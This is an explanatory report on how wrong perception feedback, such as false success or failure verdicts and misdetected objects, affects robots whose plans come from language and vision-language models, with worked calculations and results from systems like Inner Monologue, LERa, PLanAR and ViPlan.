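# Wrong perception feedback in robots planned by language models

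## How a robot planner gets feedback, and how the feedback can be wrong

Some robots take instructions in ordinary words, such as "put a coke in the top drawer", and use a language model to break them into steps. The model that chooses the next step is called the planner. It may be a plain language model, which handles only text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. To move the arm, the planner calls skills by name. Skills are short behaviours, such as "pick up the can", that engineers have trained or scripted beforehand. In many newer systems, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a short command into robot movements, replaces a whole library of skills.

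A robot's skills often fail. A can slips out of the gripper, a drawer sticks, or somebody moves the object. A planner that handles only text cannot observe these events directly, and a planner that takes images may misread them, so both depend on feedback, a report on whether the last step worked or on what is now in front of the camera. Wrong perception feedback is a report that does not match the facts. A planner can reason correctly from a false report and still send the robot to do the wrong thing.

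### The loop

The planner names a step and a skill carries it out. A perception component then examines the result and reports it as a sentence, a list of objects or a verdict of success or failure. The planner reads this report along with the instruction and the steps so far, then goes on to the next step, repeats the last one or makes a new plan.

A robot runs open loop when it carries out a plan without using any report of what happened. *VLCP* (2026) shows the effect in the simplest case, a missed grasp. It counted a grasp as failed when the hand was within 13 centimetres of the object and the gripper had closed, but the object still lay on the surface. The version that replanned recovered from many such misses, though far from all. The open-loop version recovered from none, because nothing that happened after the plan was made could change it.

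The historical model for the closed loop is *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), from a robotics group at Google. Earlier planners, including the group's own SayCan, planned as if each step would succeed. *Inner Monologue* added feedback to the planner's prompt, the running text from which a language model generates its next line. The group did not retrain the language model, but showed it the pattern with a few worked examples in the prompt. They built versions of the system for a simulated table of blocks and bowls, a real arm on a real table, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

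Huang and colleagues named the types of feedback that later work still uses in one form or another:

- Success detection is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the last skill achieved its aim. The component that gives it is a success detector, although some papers prefer verifier, checker or failure detector.
- Passive scene description is text that arrives automatically, without any request from the planner. Most often it is a list of the objects in view.
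- Active scene description is an answer to a question that the planner itself has put, for example what food there is on the table. A person or a VLM can answer; in the 2022 experiments it was always a person.

A success detector can be crude. In Inner Monologue's tests on a real table, the detector compared an object's intended position with the centre of the box that an object-recognition model drew around it afterwards. For stacking blocks, anything within 3 centimetres counted as success. The blocks were only 4 centimetres wide, so a block could miss by more than half its width and still pass. The designers chose this loose limit because the centre of the box was often not the centre of the block, and a tighter limit would have rejected good placements.

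The kitchen robot's learned detector used one model to estimate the probability that a skill had worked, given the skill's name and the first and last camera images. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system added the note "success: no" to the prompt. To reduce false reports of success, a second model used the same two images to predict which of its skills the robot had most probably just performed. The system accepted a success only if that prediction matched the skill the planner had called. In the prompt's worked examples, a successful step has no success note, so a failure that the detector misses leaves the same text in the prompt as a step that worked.

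*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the same loop with stronger components, pairing a VLM planner with a VLA. The planner issues one command, which should take no more than ten seconds, and the VLA acts on it until control returns to the planner. The return can be triggered by a timer, the planner's own estimate of how long the command will take, or a success detector. The detector is also a VLM, and its prompt defines success. An object counts as picked up if it touches the gripper and no longer touches the table, and as put into a container if it touches the container and no longer touches the gripper. The permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "uncertain". In simulation, the detector also received contact information directly from the simulator, which the detector on the real robot did not have.

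Other current systems differ mainly in where they place the check. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), the planner can write grasp and placement checks into the plan. After a failed attempt, the robot pulls back, detects the objects again and requests a new plan, at most twice. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to check the plan before the robot moves and then to check each step. When the VLM finds a failure, the robot repeats the step or the planner revises the plan, with the VLM's written explanation as a hint.

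### One can, one drawer

Huang and colleagues tested kitchen instructions such as "Put a coke in the top drawer." A reasonable plan for this one has five steps: open the drawer, find the can, pick it up, put it in the drawer, and close the drawer. The runs below are invented, but each involves a kind of error described in the literature.

Suppose first that the gripper closes just beside the can and the success detector reports that the pick-up worked. This is a false success, a report of success for a step that failed. The planner continues, so the robot moves its empty gripper to the drawer, opens the gripper and closes the empty drawer. Unless a later report contradicts the first one, the planner then declares the task done. The detector in Guardian made much the same mistake on a real robot arm when it judged a grasp successful although the robot had failed to pick up a plate.

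Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied such cases in simulation and recorded two labels for every attempt: the robot's own success flag, computed from proprioception (its sensing of its own body), and the true outcome, which came from the simulator and was hidden from every detector in the study. In a false success, the flag reports success but the attempt has failed. On a real robot, the true outcome is unknown unless a person checks. Bedi points out that some of these failures leave almost no trace in the robot's movements, such as a cube two centimetres off its target or a peg that looks seated but is not. A false success can also affect later plans. In one of the memory arrangements that Hu and colleagues tried, a VLM summarises what the robot can do from a history that marks each command "yes" or "no", and later plans draw on that summary, including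 any wrong "yes".

Now suppose the can is in the drawer, but the drawer front hides it from the camera and the detector reports failure. This is a false failure, a report of failure when the step succeeded. The planner calls the skill again, and the robot reaches for a can that is already inside or goes back to search the counter for it. Often this wastes only time. But time and attempts are limited. Hu and colleagues allowed two minutes per trial, and Pacaud and colleagues allowed three retries, so each false failure uses up time or retries that the robot may need later to recover from a real failure. A needless retry can also undo finished work if the arm knocks the can over or lifts it out.

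Errors about the scene, by contrast, can mislead the planner before any skill has run. If the object list includes a coke that is not there, perhaps because the recognition model has mistaken a red mug for it, the planner sends the arm to pick up a hallucinated object. A hallucinated object is one that the planner or a perception model treats as present although it is absent. If the list leaves out a can on the counter, the planner may look elsewhere or settle for something else. The prompt in Inner Monologue encouraged substitution with a worked example in which the robot sets out to fetch a Twix, the scene report lists only a pretzel, and the next step is to find the pretzel. Substitution is sensible when the report is right, but when the report has missed a can, the robot puts the wrong drink in the drawer.

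Recognition models tend either to miss objects or to report objects that are absent. Huang and colleagues tried two models on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD erred more by missing objects, while MDETR erred far more by reporting absent ones. Even an accurate model can leave an object off its list if something blocks the view. In their block-stacking task, the bottom block of a small tower was hidden at the start. The planner can also hallucinate objects itself. In some runs, it ignored a correct scene report and proposed skills for objects that were not there.

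The last source of error is a person. If a planner asks whether the can is in the drawer, someone across the room who saw the arm go in and come out may wrongly say yes. This has the same effect as a false success, except that few systems have any component that would question the answer. In the worked examples for Inner Monologue, the human is always right. When asked whether the robot has emptied a drawer, the person replies that the coke is still there, and the robot goes back for it. Had the person been mistaken, the robot would have gone back to an empty drawer. The kitchen experiments relied on people even more, since a human observer typed in the object lists. The paper describes this as access to an oracle, a source assumed to be correct.

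### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how a success detector and a skill behave together. The skill success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a step works. The false-success rate, a, is the share of failed steps that the detector reports as successes. The false-failure rate, b, is the share of successful steps that it reports as failures. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 100 attempts to put the can in the drawer, with p = 0.8, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

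| | Detector reports success | Detector reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can is in the drawer | 72 true successes reported | 8 false failures | 80 |
| Can is not in the drawer | 6 false successes | 14 failures caught | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Precision is the share of "success" reports that are true, here 72 out of 78, or 92.3%. Recall is the share of true successes that the detector reports, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Recall is 1 − b, and precision is p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

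Precision depends on p, so the same detector's success reports become less trustworthy when the skill gets worse. If only half the attempts work, the detector reports 45 true successes and 15 false ones, and precision drops to 75% although a and b have not changed. Precision measured with one skill therefore does not carry over to another. A detector can also have high precision and contribute nothing. If it reported success every time, it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 80% in the original example, but would catch none of the 20 failures.

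Of the 22 failure reports, 8 are false, so more than a third of the retries they prompt are needless. The share is this high, even though the detector is wrong about only one success in ten, because successes are four times as common as failures. If a detector gives a probability, as the kitchen detector did, its designers can trade one error for the other. A higher threshold for "success" generally lowers a and raises b.

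### What "false positive" means

Papers in this field use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In papers about success detectors, success is the positive result, so a false positive is a false success. Huang and colleagues use the term this way. So do Hu and colleagues, who use it for a mistaken report that a command is complete, after which the planner moves on to a new one. In papers about failure detectors, failure is the positive result, so a false positive is a false alarm. Pacaud and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 9%, meaning that their detector flagged 9% of successful executions as failures. This rate is b, while a false-positive rate from a paper on success detectors is a, so the two rates measure different errors.

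The meaning of "recall" also varies. In a paper on failure detection, it usually means the share of real failures that the detector catches, which in the table is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Bedi measures only the share of false successes that a further detector finds among attempts the robot has already logged as successes. In the table, that would be a share of the 6 false successes. From here on, this report uses "false success" and "false failure" in place of the two senses of "false positive", and "precision" and "recall" always refer to reports of success.

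Researchers disagree about what to do with feedback that contains such errors. Some think imperfect feedback is still worth having. The main early evidence for this view is Huang and colleagues' finding that planners with feedback completed more instructions in all three of their settings. Others think designers must show that a detector is reliable before the planner acts on its reports. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) support this view in *FailBench*, where they object that robot systems treat VLM verdicts as ground truth although hardly anyone has tested the judge thoroughly. A third group thinks a report is uncertain evidence, which the planner should weigh against other evidence before deciding whether to continue, check again or retry.

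## The view that imperfect feedback is still worth having

A robot that never checks its work leaves every failure uncorrected. If each step works four times in five, a six-step task run open loop succeeds only 26% of the time, because all six steps have to work. People who favour imperfect feedback compare a robot that has a fallible detector with this open-loop robot, rather than with one that has a perfect detector, which no real robot has. On that comparison, a detector can be wrong quite often and still be worth having.

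### Retrying until the detector reports success

Suppose the planner repeats a step until the success detector reports success. Each attempt can end in one of three ways:

- The step works and the detector reports success, with probability p(1 − b).
- The step fails and the detector reports success anyway, with probability (1 − p)a.
- The detector reports failure, rightly or wrongly, and the robot tries again.

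If every attempt has the same chances, retrying does not change the odds between a true report of success and a false one. It only postpones the moment when one of them arrives. The probability that the step is truly done when the robot moves on is therefore

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

This is also the detector's precision. It is greater than p whenever the detector is more likely to report success after a success (1 − b) than after a failure (a). The denominator is a weighted average of 1 − b and a, so when a is smaller, the average is below 1 − b, and dividing by it raises the result above p. If the detector tossed a coin, 1 − b would equal a, and the robot would do exactly as well as it does open loop.

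With the values from the can-and-drawer example (p = 0.8, a = 0.3, b = 0.1), the result is 0.72 / 0.78, or 0.923. A task of six such steps succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 26% open loop. The detector misses three failures in ten, yet it more than doubles the task's success rate. The robot needs an average of 1.28 attempts per step, or fewer than two extra attempts over the six steps.

A single retry brings most of the benefit. If the robot retries each of the 22 steps reported as failures and succeeds four times in five, it fixes about 11 of the 14 real failures but spoils one or two of the 8 steps that were already finished. The number of steps actually completed rises from 80 to almost 90.

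The robot cannot do better than 0.923 however often it retries, because each new attempt could also produce a false success. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, for programs that a language model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula for a system that generates many answers and submits one that a checker has accepted, and calls the limit a precision ceiling. The ceiling is not a reason to avoid using a detector, because it is higher than p for any detector that does better than chance.

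### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that retries do no harm beyond the chance of failing again. It treats a needless retry as a fresh attempt, as if the robot took the can back out of the drawer and started over. If the can stays in the drawer while the arm repeats the motions, the result is slightly better, p / [p + (1 − p)a], or 0.930. The result is worse if needless retries undo finished work that the robot cannot redo.

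*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) shows that an intervention helps if the failures it repairs outnumber the successes it spoils, so the balance depends on how many of each there were to begin with. In the example above, the detector would still help if all 8 needless retries ruined a finished step, because the robot repairs about 11 failures. A very reliable skill leaves less room for such harm. At p = 0.98, the same detector catches between one and two real failures in 100 attempts and raises about 10 false alarms on finished steps. If the robot spoiled even one in five of those steps, it would lose more successes than it gained.

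Landeg and Tambe tested the idea in simulation. They trained a small add-on to predict from a VLA's internal signals whether the current run would fail. When the predicted risk was high enough, the arm retraced its recent path and the VLA tried again. On long tasks, success rose by 7.4 percentage points for a VLA that started at 61%, and by 1.6 points for one that started at almost 95%. The weaker VLA's success rate fell by 0.2 points on a set of short tasks that it already completed 95% of the time.

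The second assumption is that errors are independent, so one failed attempt does not make the next more likely to fail, and one detector error does not make another more likely. Real failures tend to have causes that persist. Suppose one can in five is too wide for the gripper, and the robot always grasps the others. The average skill success rate is still 0.8, but the robot keeps retrying each wide can without success until the detector wrongly reports that it worked. After many wasted attempts, the robot has put 80 of 100 cans in the drawer, the same number as it would open loop.

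Iyengar measured how strong this effect can be for language models. One small model solved an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The expected figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Language models acting as judges also shared mistakes. On a related benchmark, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases where the answer was wrong. Iyengar did not study robots, but a camera that cannot see into the drawer on the first attempt usually won't on the second.

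Finally, the formula assumes unlimited attempts. This matters little with a good skill, because a robot that gets three attempts and then moves on regardless has finished the step 91.7% of the time, close to the 92.3% limit. But more attempts are not always better. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty. Even with free computing time, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, because the problems that took many attempts were harder, and a pass on a hard problem was more likely to be false. When the penalty for a false success was larger than the value of a true one, the best choice for a weak model was sometimes not to try at all. The same calculation could come out very differently for a robot that turns off a stove than for one that fetches a drink, where a false success is a nuisance.

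### Inner Monologue's task results

The classic evidence that fallible feedback helps on a real robot comes from a four-year-old experiment by Huang and colleagues. They gave an arm with a suction gripper two tabletop tasks. In one, it had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. In the other, it had to sort toy fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate onto two empty ones. They added random errors to the pick position so that the arm would often miss, and ran each task ten times with each type of feedback.

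| Feedback | Block stacking | Sorting | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list at the start only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Object list after every step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success verdicts only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Object list and success verdicts | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The feedback was far from perfect. MDETR performed worse in clutter, and it supplied the object lists, the bounding boxes used to judge success and the points the arm aimed at. For sorting, the success detector accepted any object within 10 centimetres of its intended position, because round objects rolled around the plate.

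Each type of feedback dealt with a different problem. Without updated object lists, the planner left out blocks and fruit that other objects had hidden at the start. Without success verdicts, it did not repeat a pick that had missed. With only 20 runs per row, the difference between 20% and 40% success could be luck, but the difference between 20% and 90% is too large for that.

The kitchen results need more care because a person supplied the object lists. SayCan, without feedback, completed 30.8% of instructions. Adding verdicts from the learned success detector raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. The paper gives a total of 120 evaluations, apparently shared among the three systems. Only the rise to 48.7% is evidence about feedback from a machine. The further rise to 60.4% shows what accurate scene reports can add. ViLD, the more accurate of the two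 possible replacements for the person, still missed 28% of the objects.

Most of the benefit came from runs where a person deliberately interfered to make a skill fail. In those runs, SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and none of the tasks that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen. With success verdicts, the figures were 25% for manipulation, 44.4% for drawers and 25% for moving around. When nobody interfered, success verdicts alone raised the manipulation figure from 50% to 62.5% but made no difference to the other two groups. This fits the retry argument, since a detector can't help much when few steps fail.

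Huang and colleagues also tested eight block-and-bowl tasks in simulation, running each 50 times. The average success rate across the tasks was 38% when the planner received only an object list at the start, 43% when it also received success verdicts, and 51% when it received a list of completed subgoals instead of the verdicts. All this feedback came from the simulator's record of where things were, so these results cover only correct feedback.

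Huang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback reduced planning failures in the kitchen "at the cost of introducing new failure modes to the system." False reports of failure led to extra retries, and false reports of success "add adversarial partial observability to the environment" because they hide failures from the planner. The researchers accepted these new failure modes because the overall success rate still went up.

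### Results since then

Newer systems show the same advantage with stronger models. In *VLCP*, a planner that revised its program at short intervals completed 35.1% of simulated household tasks, compared with 3.5% when the same system ran open loop. However, the simulator gave the planner exact object positions, so the result shows the value of accurate feedback. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) found that a planner allowed to replan once reached its goals more often than one that could not replan, and notes that such a planner can also correct its own misreadings of an image.

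Two other systems relied on a VLM's judgement. In *SIMPACT* (2025), a VLM judged whether the robot had reached its goal, and the system replanned if it had not. Replanning rescued three of six failed runs on one real-robot task and both failed runs on another. These counts cover only failed runs, so they would not include any harm from false alarms after a success. *VoLo* (2026) reports 41.8% success for a VLM that plans, monitors and recovers, against 12.6% for a VLA working alone. The gain over the VLA alone depended on the quality of the VLM, ranging from 7 points with a small open model to between 19 and 29 points with leading models.

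Hu and colleagues also used a success detector without simulator access on a real two-armed robot, which had to put fruit on plates of matching colour. Their best system placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, a simpler planner that worked on a timer placed 9, and a VLA without a planner placed 3. The best system also had a planner that reasoned at greater length, better scene descriptions and a memory of earlier runs, so the success detector accounts for only part of the improvement.

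Detecting a failure does not help if the robot has no good response to it. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites one study in which alarms could come too late or prompt needless interventions, and another in which researchers predicted a VLA's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably raised the success rate. The retry formula omits this problem because it assumes that another attempt is always available and as likely to succeed as the first.

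### LERa's test with an unreliable checker

*LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the view directly, by making the checker worse on purpose. LERa stands for "look, explain, replan". When the checker reports that an action has failed, a VLM describes the camera image and the likely cause, explains how to fix the problem, and writes a new plan.

The researchers tested it on ALFRED-ChaOS, a set of 502 simulated household episodes. In half of them, they changed an object's state so that the robot's original plan no longer fitted, for example by leaving open a microwave that the plan said to open. The robot always began with a plan that was correct for the unchanged room.

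Three versions of the test flipped the checker's verdict at random with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, so a and b are equal. A fourth version used the checker from FILM, an earlier household system, which had an error rate of about 2.5%. A small VLM, MiniGPT-v2, did the replanning. The table shows the share of episodes completed, first in rooms that also appear in ALFRED's training data and then in new rooms.

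| Checker error | Known rooms, no replanning | Known rooms, LERa | New rooms, no replanning | New rooms, LERa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% (FILM) | 33.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 20.5% |

LERa did better than the agent without replanning at every error rate, by roughly 8 to 15 points. Pchelintsev and colleagues conclude that replanning is worthwhile even with an unreliable checker. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that an agent which already depends on an unreliable checker does better if it can replan. An open-loop agent would have scored the same at every error rate, but the agent without replanning also got worse as the checker did, so the checker's verdicts must have affected its behaviour.

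The paper's main experiment includes a rough substitute, an agent that follows its plan strictly and skips any action it cannot carry out. It completed 33.0% of episodes in known rooms and 31.7% in new ones. LERa did slightly better than this agent with a 5% error rate and clearly worse with 10%. The comparison is uncertain because the agent's scores are identical to those in the FILM row and may come from the same runs. If the comparison holds, using a checker with a 10% error rate was worse than using none.

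The retry formula predicts the opposite, since 1 − b would be 0.9 and a only 0.1. The most likely explanation is that replanning after a false failure does harm. LERa rewrites the plan instead of just repeating the step, and a small VLM can easily make a working plan worse. False failures also add up over a long task. If ten steps in a row succeed and b is 0.1, the chance of at least one false failure is 65%. In known rooms, the share of replans that got the agent past the problem fell from 54% at a 5% error rate to 35% at 15%. In a separate block-moving test, Pchelintsev and colleagues saw new plans move blocks that were already in the right place, especially when a smaller model had written the plans.

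LERa was also tested on a real arm, where a VLM trained for the purpose checked each action. It replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. In one of them, the object detector had mistaken a green pear for an apple, and the plan was to remove the apple and a lemon from the table. The gripper could not lift the pear. LERa first ordered another attempt, then, after the pear had turned slightly, identified that it was not an apple and dropped that step. The correct report that the grasp had failed led the system to detect the mistake about the object. But the trials had no comparison without replanning, and the paper does not give the checker's error rate on the real arm.

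### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments compare some feedback with none, using whatever error rate the detector had. Huang and colleagues published task results but no values of a and b for their success detectors, so nobody can check their results against the retry formula or work out how much worse the detectors could have been before the benefit disappeared. Feedback also helps most when a robot misses often and a second try is easy and safe. The errors added in the table experiments and the deliberate interference in the kitchen both created these conditions.

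Hu and colleagues varied the detector's error rate in simulation and found that their system tolerated moderate error but not high error. To find the point at which feedback stops being worth having on a real robot, an experiment would need to keep the skills fixed, raise a and b separately, and run the same tasks with a planner that ignores the detector.

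## The view that a detector must be shown reliable before the planner trusts it

People who want detectors tested first argue that an error rate that looks small for one verdict can leave a long task with little chance of success. A six-step task needs at least six verdicts, and a household chore can need dozens. A designer who has never measured the error rate cannot tell whether the detector is good enough for the task. On this view, the gains from imperfect feedback show only that some detectors were good enough in the settings where researchers tried them.

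### Feedback that nobody has validated

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use language, checking whether each paper's experiments supported the role it gave to language. They point out that "a loop can consume feedback whose validity has not been established." If a robot retries after every report of failure, the loop works in the sense that the reports change what the robot does next, but the reports may still be false.

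The audit distinguishes revision, closure and recovery. Revision means that the planner rewrites its plan after a report. Closure means that the new plan also changes what the robot attempts, and recovery requires a better outcome as well. Only 30 of the 105 papers (28.6%) reported an observed outcome that changed a later attempt.

In 53 of the audited papers, language had no role in adjusting behaviour to new evidence, so one would not expect a closed loop. The audit does not count how many papers measured their detectors' error rates. One author led the coding, and the collection was not meant to be exhaustive. The audit is therefore better evidence that closing a loop and validating its feedback are separate achievements than of how often researchers neglect validation.

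One of its examples is Statler, a system in which a language model keeps a written record of the state of the world. Statler may update the record based on what an attempted action was supposed to do, without a separate observation that the action worked. In the can-and-drawer example, the record could place the can in the drawer even though the gripper had closed without grasping it.

Inner Monologue fed success detection back to the planner but did not publish the detector's error rates. Researchers have mostly scored other success detectors' verdicts after the event, which measures the quality of the verdicts but not their effect on a robot. Guo, Li and colleagues conclude that a learned detector supports a claim about behaviour only to the extent that it has been validated for the setting where the robot uses it.

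### PLanAR's sorting trials

*AgenticLab* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from a real robot. Its system is called PLanAR in the current version of the paper. A VLM translates the instruction and a camera image into a formal description of the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A symbolic planner, a conventional program that uses logic, then searches for a sequence of actions to reach the goal.

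The VLM also checks the robot's work. Before each action, an action checker uses it to test whether the preconditions hold, such as the hand being empty and nothing lying on top of the target. After the action, the checker uses it to test whether the expected effects have appeared, such as the robot holding the object. A goal checker evaluates the final scene.

In the main test, one VLM did all these jobs. The researchers built eight such pipelines and tested each in 20 trials of sorting objects with a real arm, using six sets of fruit, blocks, toys and tools. Three pipelines used LangSAM, a tool that outlines the part of an image matching a text description, to locate objects.

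| Pipeline | Trials completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 334 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro with LangSAM | 70% | 524 s |
| Gemini Robotics | 50% | 382 s |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 25% | 538 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 1,283 s |
| GPT-4o with LangSAM | 5% | 299 s |
| GPT-5.2 with LangSAM | 0% | not given |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0% | not given |

An earlier version of the paper gives 75% for Gemini 3 Flash, a difference of one trial. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so its score is weak evidence about newer models.

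The pipelines failed for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned well but located objects unreliably, which led to repeated queries and very long runs. Replacing only its object detector raised its success rate from 10% to 70%. GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max failed mainly at checking whether an action had succeeded. Typically, the robot picked up an object and the VLM then falsely reported that the object was not in the gripper.

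The appendix prints some of the checker's failure verdicts. In one, GPT-5.2 describes the gripper as open and empty after an attempt to pick up a pack of Oreos, and marks all three expected effects as missing. In another, Qwen-VL-Plus reports failure because it finds no can in the scene, but the can should also be gone from the table after a successful pick. The wording of the question may have contributed to these verdicts, since the effects in these examples contain the placeholder "?x" instead of the object's name.

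Guo, Mai and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

- For the action checker, they took 61 checks from the robot's own runs, covering seven scenes and five tasks.
- For the object detector, they used 21 camera images and scored whether the predicted point fell on the object and how well the predicted box matched it.
- For the goal checker, they used 16 final scenes, which five people had labelled.
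- For the grasp planner, they used 50 proposed grasps, labelled by what happened when the robot tried them.

On the grasp test, VLMs small enough to run locally often gave the same verdict almost every time, so their verdicts carried almost no information.

### Whether one wrong verdict ruins the run

Guo, Mai and colleagues attribute the low scores to compounding checker errors. Sorting three objects takes three picks and three placements, and they count one call to the action checker for each. All six checks are correct in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of trials if the checker is right 90% of the time, and in 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, if it is right half the time. The published algorithm checks each action before and after, which would make twelve calls and lower the figures to 28% and 0.02%.

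This calculation gives the probability of a run without any wrong verdict. It equals the probability of success only if a single wrong verdict always ruins the run and the robot's skills never fail. The retry formula assumes that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. The table compares the two for a six-step task with one verdict per attempt. The retry column assumes a skill success rate of 0.8 and a detector that is equally accurate after successes and failures.

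| Accuracy of each verdict | One wrong verdict ruins the run | Robot retries until the detector reports success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 53% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 26% |

With retries, a coin-flip detector still leaves each step's probability of success at p, but the robot takes about twice as many attempts. The gap between 1.6% and 26% comes entirely from what happens after an error.

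PLanAR's algorithm can recover from many errors. Suppose the robot has picked up a lemon and the VLM wrongly reports an empty gripper. The system takes a new image and rechecks the preconditions of the same pick, one of which is an empty hand. If the VLM now recognises the lemon in the gripper, this precondition fails and the system makes a new plan from the current scene. The mistake adds some time and a few queries.

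A false success can also be caught later. If the robot misses the lemon but the VLM reports a successful pick, the next action is to place the lemon, and checking the precondition that the robot is holding it can reveal the error. The goal checker can also catch it at the end. An isolated error should therefore seldom ruin a sorting run.

A recurring error is much more serious. If the VLM overlooks the lemon again in the next image, the robot tries to pick up something it is already holding. If a VLM never recognises held objects, b is 1 and the robot cannot get past its first successful pick, however short the task. This would explain GPT-5.2's score at least as well as compounding does.

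The 20 trials cannot show whether the checker's errors compound or recur, since both explanations predict almost no successes. A task with a single object could distinguish them. The researchers count two verdicts for such a task, so a robot whose checker is 50% accurate should succeed in about a quarter of the trials if errors only compound, and in almost none if they recur.

The retry assumption suits sorting, where putting one fruit in the wrong bin does not affect the others and the robot can usually try again. The assumption that one error ruins the run suits tasks whose steps depend on each other or cannot be undone. In stacking, a false success at the bottom of the tower leaves every later block in the wrong place, and a false failure can send the gripper back to a tower that was already correct.

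Guo, Mai and colleagues tested sorting and stacking with the checks on and off. In the stacking test, they moved the target block during the first grasp, so every run began with a failure. Without checks, the robot never completed the stack. With only a check at the end, it kept stacking after the mistake, then had to replan from a more complicated arrangement, which took extra actions and time. With a check after every action, it could correct the mistake immediately.

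This result complicates the case for withholding trust. Wrong verdicts do serious damage in stacking, but the robot failed at the task completely when it had no verdicts. Switching off an unproven detector is therefore not a safe default, and the designer has to find out how reliable it is or find a better one.

### High accuracy and failed tasks in ViPlan

In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a VLM in simulation. In one, the VLM chooses the actions itself. In the other, a symbolic planner chooses them and the VLM answers yes-no questions about the scene, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The researchers measured the accuracy of each answer and the success of each task, and have since added newer models.

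The questions begin before the robot acts, because the symbolic planner needs a complete description of the starting scene. Further questions check the preconditions and effects of every action. If an answer conflicts with the expected one, the VLM has to describe the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan.

The hardest block-stacking tasks have six blocks and four columns. The planner needs facts about which block is on which, which column each block is in, which blocks are on top, and how the columns are ordered from left to right. That is 84 facts before the first move, not counting pairs of an object with itself. Merler and colleagues report that an episode can require up to 120 correct answers. At 98% accuracy, 120 independent answers would all be correct only 9% of the time.

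Many of the VLMs answered more than 90% of the block questions correctly, but their task results varied widely. Each success rate below comes from 25 tasks.

| Model | Correct answers, simple tasks | Simple tasks solved | Correct answers, hard tasks | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 96% | 98% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 99% | 92% | 98% | 8% |
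| Gemma-3 12B | 96% | 4% | 91% | 0% |

Compounding explains why success falls so far below accuracy, but not why three models with the same accuracy on hard tasks solved 60%, 36% and 8% of them. InternVL3.5 38B also succeeded more often than the calculation allows. Even at 98.5% accuracy, the highest value that rounds to 98%, 84 independent answers would all be right only 28% of the time. Either many of its wrong answers did no lasting harm, or they were concentrated in the episodes it failed.

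Some questions matter much more than others for planning. The only available action, moving a block to a column, always depends on whether the block is on top of its column but never on the order of the columns, which accounts for 24 of the 84 starting facts. The stronger models answered the questions about column order almost perfectly but did worse on the one about the top block, where some weaker models were close to guessing. Average accuracy combines both kinds of question, so it can hide a weakness on the one the planner needs answered correctly.

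Wrong answers about preconditions could leave the system stuck. In one episode, the VLM answered that an orange block was not on top of its column when it was, so the symbolic planner rejected a valid move, found no other plan and stopped. In a household episode, the VLM answered that an open window was closed, so the planner told the robot to open it. Attempting an impossible action like this leaves the scene unchanged, and the researchers had set the models to give the same answer to the same input. The robot could therefore repeat the attempt indefinitely.

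The researchers tried to break such loops by adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt, with a warning that some answers might be wrong. Average success barely changed, staying at 47% on the block tasks and rising from 4% to 5% on the household tasks.

In the main block test, every legal move worked, so the checks after each move had no failures to catch and could only do harm. Merler and colleagues therefore ran a variant, on a preliminary version of the benchmark and without GPT-5.2, in which each action had a 10% chance of failing. Results hardly changed. On hard tasks, InternVL3.5 38B solved 68% instead of 60%, and InternVL3.5 8B solved 16% instead of 8%. Each difference is two tasks out of 25, which is well within chance.

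The lack of any decline is good evidence that feedback from an accurate model helps. Hard tasks take 8 to 15 moves, so a robot following a perfect plan without feedback would finish without a failed move only 21% to 43% of the time. InternVL3.5 38B did better than that, even though it also had to work out the starting scene from an image.

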